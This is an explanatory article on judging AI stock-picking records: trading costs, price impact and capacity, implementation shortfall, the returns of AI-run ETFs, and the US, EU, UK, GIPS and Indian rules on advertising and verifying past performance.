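Suppose an AI strategy earns 10 basis points a day before costs and replaces its whole portfolio every day. It sells everything and buys new stocks with the proceeds, so it pays for trading twice:

*net return = gross return − 2 × cost per side*

At 3 basis points per side, the strategy earns 10 − 6 = 4 basis points a day after costs, or about 10.6% over a year of 252 trading days. At 6 basis points per side, it loses 2 basis points a day, or 4.9% a year. A paper account that ignores costs would show a 28.6% gain in both cases.

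Chen and Pu report an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, which would exceed either cost even if their chatbot replaced all 20 stocks daily. But if the beta problem described earlier accounts for two-thirds of that alpha, the remaining 6 or so basis points would exceed only the lower cost.

Costs also make skill harder to prove. If the volatility of alpha is 8% a year, a tester needs about 200 trading days for an 80% chance of detecting an alpha of 10 basis points a day. Detecting the 4 basis points that remain after costs takes about 1,250 trading days, or five years.

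Trading less often reduces trading costs, but it doesn't work for an AI whose forecasts are useful for only a day. At 6 basis points per side, replacing the whole portfolio daily costs about 30% of its value a year, while replacing it monthly costs 1.4%.

### Price impact and capacity

A large order uses up the shares on offer at the best price and has to pay more for the rest. The usual estimate of this *price impact* is the square-root rule:

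*impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)*

Impact is the percentage by which the order moves the price against the trader. Volatility is measured per day, and average daily volume is the number of shares normally traded in a day. The constant *c* is usually near 1, the value Wang used. If a stock's volatility is 2% a day and the order equals 1% of its daily volume, impact is 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points. An order four times as large has twice the impact on four times as many shares, so its total cost is eight times as high.

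The rule describes an average, so a single order can cost much more or less. *The Implementation Shortfall of Institutional Equity Trades* (Bikker, Spierdijk and van der Sluis, 2004) found that the price effect also depended on the investor's style, the stock's recent momentum and the trading venue.

Price impact limits a strategy's *capacity*, or how much money it can handle. Suppose an AI picks 20 small companies each month, and they beat the benchmark by 1% a month before costs. Each stock trades $5 million a day and has a daily volatility of 3%. The spread and fees cost 15 basis points per side, and *c* is 1.

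| Portfolio | Order per stock | Impact per side | Net gain per month | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.09% | 0.51% | $510 |
| $600,000 | $30,000 | 0.23% | 0.24% | $1,410 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% | $1,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 0.95% | -1.20% | -$120,000 |

The strategy earns the most money at about $600,000 and loses money above roughly $1.4 million. A paper record that deducts only the spread and fees would show a gain of 0.7% a month at every size. Splitting each order over several days would raise the capacity, but the picks might lose some of their value in the meantime.

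Orders for large companies' shares move the price far less. If a stock trades $2 billion a day with a volatility of 1.5%, an order for $500,000 moves the price by only about 2 basis points. How much money a strategy can take in also depends on its turnover. Alpha Architect's *Factor Investing and Trading Costs* (2021) reviews three studies and concludes that momentum, which requires frequent trading, has a fairly low capacity. Strategies based on company size, value and profitability can take in the most money.

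### Implementation shortfall and Value Line

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave a name to the difference between a paper portfolio's return and the return of the real portfolio that tries to match it. For a single purchase, the formula in *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) can be rearranged into three parts:

*shortfall = filled shares × (price paid − decision price) + unfilled shares × (final price − decision price) + fees*

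Suppose an investor decides to buy 100 shares at $50, but only 60 fill, at an average of $50.20. The price later reaches $53, and fees are $1. The paper profit is $300 and the real profit is $167, a shortfall of $133. The extra 20 cents per share accounts for $12 of that, and the 40 missing shares account for $120. A tester who compares prices only on completed trades would miss most of the shortfall.

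*Same Book, Different Fills* (2026), a paper on simulating orders, instead assumes that the trader buys any missing shares at the deadline, at whatever the market price is then. Either method is reasonable if the tester chooses it in advance.

Perold's best-known example is Value Line, a company that ranks stocks from 1 (best) to 5 and also runs mutual funds. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) reports that from 1979 to 1991, a paper portfolio based on the company's rankings returned 26.2% a year, while the Value Line fund returned 16.1%. At those rates, money in the paper portfolio would grow to 2.7 times as much as the same amount in the fund after 12 years.

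The fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, so Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation. The fund traded slightly later, to avoid buying ahead of the subscribers. If the subscribers' orders had already raised prices, the fund paid more because the advice was popular, and a paper account can't show that extra cost.

In later years, trading costs were not the main problem. Opdyke and Kim (2004) reported in *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund* that Value Line's approach would have gained nearly 76% over the five years to December 2003, while Value Line's own fund lost 19%. The fund's managers had bought stocks ranked as low as 3 in the hope of finding overlooked winners. An independent fund that followed the top 100 stocks every week gained 12.4% from June 2003 to September 2004, compared with 11.6% for the S&P 500 and 3.1% for Value Line's fund. The independent fund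 was therefore able to follow the rankings at a tolerable cost, at least in those 15 months, but its lead over the index was far too small to confirm the paper record.

Ordinary stock strategies also lose much of their return in practice. Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return (Unabridged)* (2017) compared the paper returns of several factors with what US mutual funds earned from them between 1991 and 2016. Funds earned half or less of the paper return on value stocks, and investors got no benefit from momentum. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* found a smaller gap of 2% to 4% a year. That gap includes trading costs and the return an investor gives up by holding a cheaper, less exact version of the portfolio. Patton and Weller (2018) note that comparisons with real funds tend to understate the cost for a typical fund, because funds that can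 trade a factor cheaply are likely to hold more of it.

### When people follow the advice

A recommendation log measures the return from buying every pick on time and continuing after losses, which few people do. Suppose 19 of an AI's 20 picks match the benchmark and the other beats it by 60%. The log would show an average gain of 3% over the benchmark, but a follower who skips five picks at random has a one-in-four chance of missing the winner and only matching the benchmark.

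People also tend to invest more after good results and leave after bad ones. Suppose a fund gains 50% in its first year with $1,000 from investors. The result attracts another $10,000, and the fund then loses 20% in its second year. Its published two-year return is +20%, but the investors put in $11,000 and have $9,200 left, a loss of 16%. The published figure, called the *time-weighted* return, correctly measures the strategy's performance but not what happened to the investors' money.

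Assets in Value Line's fund fell from about $500 million in 1999 to less than $200 million in 2004, partly because of losses and partly because investors left. Arnott (2006) names several causes of shortfall, including chasing winners, choosing investments that feel comfortable, holding idle cash and letting the mix of assets drift.

An AI agent that trades automatically removes some of these problems, but its owner can still change the instructions or withdraw the money. In the memecoin contest, where all the agents used the same model, Barton and colleagues found that 41% of the 87 owners who used the app's controls but never its chat made a profit, compared with 16% of all accounts. These owners may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to chatting. Still, an AI's record depends partly on who uses it, so a follower should log their own trades next to the AI's picks and calculate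 both returns.

### AI-run funds

Funds run with the help of AI offer longer records with real money. One of the longest belongs to the Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ), a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, which opened in October 2017. It follows an index built by EquBot, whose model runs on IBM's Watson platform and analyzes news, social media, analysts' reports and company accounts. That is a substantial use of AI, but the record began years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. AIEQ was also actively managed, rather than following an index, until its 2023–24 financial year.

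Nearly all its money is in large US companies, so the S&P 500 is a suitable benchmark. Amplify ETFs' *Annual Shareholder Report* (2024) gives this comparison up to September 30, 2024, with dividends included:

| Period | AIEQ, per year | S&P 500, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 27.0% | 36.4% |
| Last five years | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Since launch | 8.2% | 14.3% |

By then the index had gained about 154% since the fund's launch. Amplify ETFs reported that AIEQ itself had gained 125% by the end of October 2026, two years later. The fund gained 7.4% in the first ten months of 2026, but a fall in November left it up only 1.2% for the year by November 25, according to Trackinsight's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*. In Wang's data, an S&P 500 fund gained 12.1% between January 2 and November 11.

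Trading costs don't seem to explain this. EquBot's index is effectively a paper portfolio, and its poor results barely changed when the fund bought it with real money. In the year to September 2026, the index returned 10.45% and the fund 9.70%. The 0.75-point gap matches the fund's 0.75% fee. The comparison could hide price impact, because the fund's buying would also raise the prices in the index, but a fund of about $110 million barely moves the share prices of large companies.

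PortfoliosLab estimates a beta of 1.16 and an alpha of -5.0% a year for this record against the S&P 500. If the index's volatility was about 19%, the standard error of the alpha over almost nine years is about 3 percentage points, which gives a *t* of roughly -1.7. That is just short of statistical significance, so even this record doesn't prove that the picks were bad, though it makes a large positive alpha very unlikely.

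The Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF (GPT) is closer to what people now mean by AI picks. It opened in September 2024 as the Intelligent Livermore ETF, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as its "investment committee". The company tells the models to propose investments inspired by famous investors such as Warren Buffett, according to InvestmentNews' *New Chatbot ETF promises to invest like Buffett, Druckenmiller* (2024). People still design the process and write the instructions.

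The fund lost 3.4% in the rest of 2024, then gained 24.9% in 2025 and another 13.0% by mid-2026. Because it can hold foreign companies, a global index is a useful comparison. MSCI reports that its world index returned 21.1% in 2025. Against the S&P 500, PortfoliosLab estimates an alpha of 0.56% a year, but the standard error is about 9 points, too large to tell whether the fund is excellent or terrible. The fund is small, with $23.6 million in assets in September 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF (GPT)*.

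Other funds use AI in narrower ways. The table combines fund descriptions from CXO Advisory with 2026 returns up to October 1 from NerdWallet's *The Best AI ETFs and How to Start Investing*. It also includes a fairer benchmark than the S&P 500 where there is one.

| Fund | Role of AI | Fairer benchmark | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRAFT momentum (AMOM) | Helps choose large US stocks with momentum | A US momentum fund | 26.1% |
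| VanEck (BUZZ) | Measures opinion online; fixed rules choose US stocks | S&P 500 | 18.4% |
| WisdomTree US (AIVL) | Model chooses US value stocks | A US value fund | 11.1% |
| WisdomTree international (AIVI) | Model chooses value stocks outside the US and Canada | An international value fund | 10.4% |
| StockSnips (NEWZ) | Scores the tone of news about US companies | A fund of the whole US market | 7.3% |

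AMOM's 26.1% is the highest of these returns, but nobody can tell how much the AI contributed without comparing it to the return of an ordinary momentum fund. Returns also depend on the start date. CXO Advisory counts the two WisdomTree funds only from the beginning of 2022, when they hired an adviser that uses AI.

A list of current funds also leaves out the failures. Two Teucrium funds used machine learning to bet for and against agricultural commodities and base metals, and both closed in 2024. Funds often close because they attract too little money, which poor returns commonly cause, so the average return of surviving funds probably overstates how well AI-run funds have done as a group. CXO Advisory sensibly keeps both closed funds in its comparison.

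### Is a small real-money test better than a careful paper test?

A real account can reveal problems that a simulator's builder never thought of. A broker may reject an order, a stock may be impossible to borrow, or half an order may fill just before the price jumps. By contrast, the paper accounts in Barton and colleagues' second fleet filled every order at the current price. Running hundreds of versions and hiding the losers also costs more with real accounts, though mutual fund incubation shows that some companies will pay to do this on a smaller scale.

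Execution costs are quick to measure. If the difference between the real price and the paper price has a standard deviation of 10 basis points across orders, the standard error of the average after 100 independent orders is 1 basis point. A few weeks of trading can therefore show whether the strategy in the earlier example pays 3 or 6 basis points per side.

A real-money account provides no more observations of skill than a paper account that follows the same picks, because both are exposed to the same market. The accounts in Alpha Arena were therefore no better evidence of forecasting skill than careful paper accounts would have been over the same weeks. Real-money accounts may even be worse evidence in the long run, because a tester losing real money is more likely to stop early, while a paper account can continue for years at little cost.

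Small orders are also a poor guide to large ones. The real-money orders in that second fleet ranged from $14 to $2,000, and by the square-root rule, an order 100 times as large has ten times the impact. Small orders are not always cheap for their size, either. Leinweber examined 13,651 purchases by a large US pension plan in 1991 and found that the smaller trades accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs. The larger trades, which went to more expensive brokers, cost less than expected.

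The most efficient design is to keep the full log on paper and send real orders for a random sample of the picks. The sample has to be random because a tester who chooses the picks may send only the orders that look easy to fill. The tester can then recalculate the whole paper record with the measured costs and use the square-root rule to estimate the price impact at the size they plan to invest. If real orders cost 6 basis points per side instead of the assumed 3, a daily strategy that looked profitable on paper may not be, and the tester can abandon it within a month instead of waiting years to find out whether its picks were good.

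## Who checks published records, and what may be advertised?

Most people first see an AI's track record in an advertisement, where they can't inspect the log or prices behind it. Regulators limit what these advertisements may show, and a few organizations check the figures. But each rule covers only certain kinds of businesses, and most of the rules might not apply to a general chatbot.

### Hypothetical results in the United States

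The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted its Marketing Rule for investment advisers in December 2020. The rule defines *hypothetical performance* as results that no portfolio of the adviser actually achieved, including backtests, model portfolios and projected returns. A carefully timestamped paper portfolio therefore falls into the same category as a backtest tuned for months, although it is much better evidence. A small account with the adviser's own money doesn't count as hypothetical, even if it follows the same picks as the paper portfolio.

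An adviser who advertises hypothetical results must:

1. have policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience;
2. give that audience enough information to understand how the adviser calculated the results and what they assume;
3. give enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on them.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said advisers generally couldn't show hypothetical results to a mass audience, so a public website is usually the wrong place for a backtest. In other ways, the rule is looser for hypothetical results than for real ones. Advertisements with real results generally have to cover the past one, five and ten years. Those with hypothetical results don't, but a general ban on unfairly chosen dates still applies.

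Returns after fees must appear at least as prominently as returns before fees. In January 2026, SEC staff clarified that when expected fees differ from past fees, advisers have some choice in how they show the effect, according to Dechert's *Practical Takeaways from SEC’s Latest Marketing FAQs*.

The first enforcement action under the rule came on August 21, 2023, according to a timeline from CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals. It concerned Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan hadn't disclosed that the figure assumed the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year. It also lacked the policies the rule requires. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid an $850,000 penalty and gave up about $192,000 in gains and interest. The case covered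 other faults too, so the penalty wasn't only for the advertisement.

A gain of about 21% in three weeks is enough to produce Titan's figure, because repeating it for a year multiplies the money by 28. An account traded without skill, with a volatility of 100% a year, has roughly a one-in-five chance of gaining that much in three weeks. Annualizing the results of the live contests described earlier would be just as misleading, because those contests lasted only a few weeks or months.

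### Who falls outside the rule

The Marketing Rule applies to advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to be. The SEC counted 15,555 of them in September 2023. Even a message to one person can count as an advertisement if it includes hypothetical results. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) describes exceptions for answers to unsolicited requests and for one-on-one communications with investors in a private fund.

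Newsletters are often exempt. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher who had lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions could keep publishing his newsletters without registering, because they gave every reader the same impersonal advice. An "AI stock picks" newsletter that sends everyone the same list may therefore be able to advertise a backtest without meeting the three conditions.

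A chatbot is harder to classify than a newsletter. Its answers can be much more personal, but the law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay, and a company that sells a general assistant may not fit that definition. Laws against fraud apply to false claims about returns whether or not the company is an adviser.

Brokers answer to a different body, FINRA, which has generally prohibited them from projecting returns. A FINRA proposal to loosen that ban was still under discussion in early 2026, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues explain that the proposal would let brokers show projections for funds and individual securities, under rules similar to the SEC's.

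### The warning on simulated futures trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. Its Rule 4.41, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a fixed warning beside any simulated results of a commodity pool operator, a commodity trading advisor or their principals. The warning states that the results have "certain inherent limitations" and don't represent actual trading. It also states that they may not correctly account for market factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that simulated programs are designed with hindsight.

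The warning must be prominent. A letter from the CFTC confirms that a trading advisor can use either the CFTC's wording or that of the National Futures Association (NFA). For members with little or no experience trading real accounts, the NFA (2019) version adds that customers should be particularly wary of relying on those members' hypothetical results.

Rule 4.41 covers futures and similar contracts, so it doesn't apply to an AI that recommends only shares. For those contracts, it is broader than the Marketing Rule because it applies even to trading advisors who are exempt from registration. Its fixed warning includes a sentence about hindsight that describes a backtest well but also appears beside forward records, whose picks were made without hindsight. A reader therefore can't tell from the warning which kind of record it accompanies.

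### European and British rules

European Union rules come closer to requiring a recommendation log. Under a 2016 regulation, investment firms, independent analysts and others whose main business is producing recommendations must give readers access to a list of all their recommendations from the past 12 months. The list shows each recommendation's date, direction and any price target, along with the market price at the time. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

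Nobody has to calculate or verify returns from these lists, but anyone who saves the list every year will have a complete log, including the losers. The rules cover recommendations meant for the public, so they probably don't cover a chatbot's answer to one user's question.

The EU's MiFID II rules require a prominent warning on simulated results shown to retail clients. The simulation must also be based on the actual past performance of the same investment or index, or of one that is very similar or underlies it. A new fund tracking an old index can meet this requirement much more easily than an AI strategy that nobody used during the simulated period.

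In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI and must still act in clients' best interests. In March 2025 it warned the public that general AI tools are not authorized to give investment advice and may rely on outdated or wrong information. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained in its *AI Update* (2024) how its existing rules apply to firms that use AI. None of these documents sets a standard for an AI's track record.

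### Composites and their verifiers

The rules described so far mostly restrict what an advertisement may contain, and nobody outside the firm has to check the figures before publication. The *Global Investment Performance Standards* (GIPS), which CFA Institute maintains, provide for an outside check, but they are voluntary, and only organizations that manage real assets can claim to follow them.

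A firm that does so must put every fee-paying account it controls into at least one *composite*, a group of accounts with a similar strategy. It has to define the composite by its strategy, not by its results, and keep closed accounts in the history. The composite's return is an average weighted by the accounts' values:

| Account | Value at the start | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | +20% |
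| B | $3 million | +5% |
| C | $6 million | -2% |
| Composite | $10 million | +2.3% |

A firm without such a rule could advertise account A and leave out the other two. But firms may exclude accounts that pay no fee, so a firm could still try several strategies with its own money and build a composite only around the one that did well, much as fund companies do with incubation.

Under GIPS, simulated results count as *theoretical performance*. A firm may show them separately, with a label, but can't put them in a composite or join them to a real record. Suppose an AI strategy returned 25% a year in a five-year backtest and 3% in its one real year. Joining the two would give a six-year record of about 21% a year, although the investors earned 3%.

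A verifier tests whether a firm designed its policies for composites and calculations to comply with GIPS and applied them firm-wide. Verification doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any particular report. For more assurance, a firm can order a separate examination of one composite. Neither check assesses the manager's skill.

### India's official log

India has the closest official counterpart to a recommendation log. Its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), used to bar investment advisers and research analysts from mentioning past performance in advertisements. SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025) lifted the ban for results that an official agency has verified. CARE Ratings' *SEBI Chairman Shri Tuhin Kanta Pandey inaugurates PaRRVA pilot launch* (2025) describes the agency as the first of its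 kind in the world.

The process works like this:

1. An adviser or analyst sends each recommendation to a data center at the National Stock Exchange, either when clients receive it or at the end of that day.
2. The exchange combines the recommendations with market data and calculates the returns and risks by a published method.
3. CARE Ratings, a credit rating agency, takes full responsibility for the verification and publishes the figures on its website.

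Companies that sell trading algorithms through brokers can take part too, so an AI trading system could qualify. A general chatbot couldn't enroll by itself, because the scheme covers only regulated businesses.

The reporting deadline is good but not perfect, because an analyst who recommends a stock at 10 a.m. and reports it after the close knows how the price moved that day before the pick enters the record. SEBI lets the deadline vary with the type of recommendation. A few hours hardly matter for a one-year holding period, but end-of-day reporting would make the record of a same-day trade worthless.

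The advertising rules directly address the problem of picking the best of many portfolios. An adviser who cites one verified portfolio must also state how many portfolios the agency verified and the range of their returns. Readers who know that the portfolio was the best of ten, for example, can allow for that when judging its return. The rules also fix the reporting periods and bar advertisements about single-stock picks from naming a stock.

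The agency's verification relies on data the advisers submit, though, as SEBI's required disclaimers state. An adviser could give clients a pick and leave it out of the record, and a client might be the only person able to notice. The disclaimers also say that a client's actual return may differ from the verified one, for the reasons covered in the previous section.

### Slow take-up

The pilot began in December 2025. Regular service started on May 4, 2026, according to SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026). Until May 3, 2028, advisers and analysts who enrolled in time may also show clients certified results from before the launch. After that, they may show only verified figures. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved the enrollment deadline from August 3, 2026, to September 3 after requests from the industry.

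By October 12, about 360 advisers and analysts, roughly one in ten of those registered, had joined the return verification platform, according to Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026). Only four of the large brokers had joined. No algorithm providers had, so there were no verified records yet for the group most likely to include AI trading systems.

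Cost is one reason. A large broker that offers advice or research pays up to 10 million rupees a year, though smaller firms pay less. Participants must also send their recommendations through the platform for 90 days before they can use the results. CARE Ratings disputes that interest is weak and calls enrollment robust.

Under an advertising code of October 8, 2026, regulated firms may cite ratings or rankings only from the agency, and the underlying survey must cover all relevant firms in the category, according to Business Standard's *Sebi notifies common ad code, allows celebrity endorsements for brands* (2026). About a tenth of advisers and analysts are enrolled, so that condition would be hard for a ranking based on verified returns alone to meet.

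### What a verified record can't settle

Verification rules out some explanations for a good record, such as invented picks or arithmetic errors, but it doesn't rule out luck. An alpha of 6% a year over three years, with a volatility of 10%, has a *t*-statistic of only 1.04 whether or not an agency has confirmed it.

Verification can make a lucky record more persuasive. If 360 participants have no skill and their results are independent, the top participant's information ratio after a year will average about 3, and an official ranking would list that participant first.

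An official agency provides safeguards that a private timestamped log lacks. It calculates results independently, rules forbid showing only the winners, and a regulator can punish firms that break those rules. But an agency that receives only picks can't see the prompts and models a company rejected before enrolling, and it may not notice if the company later replaces the model.
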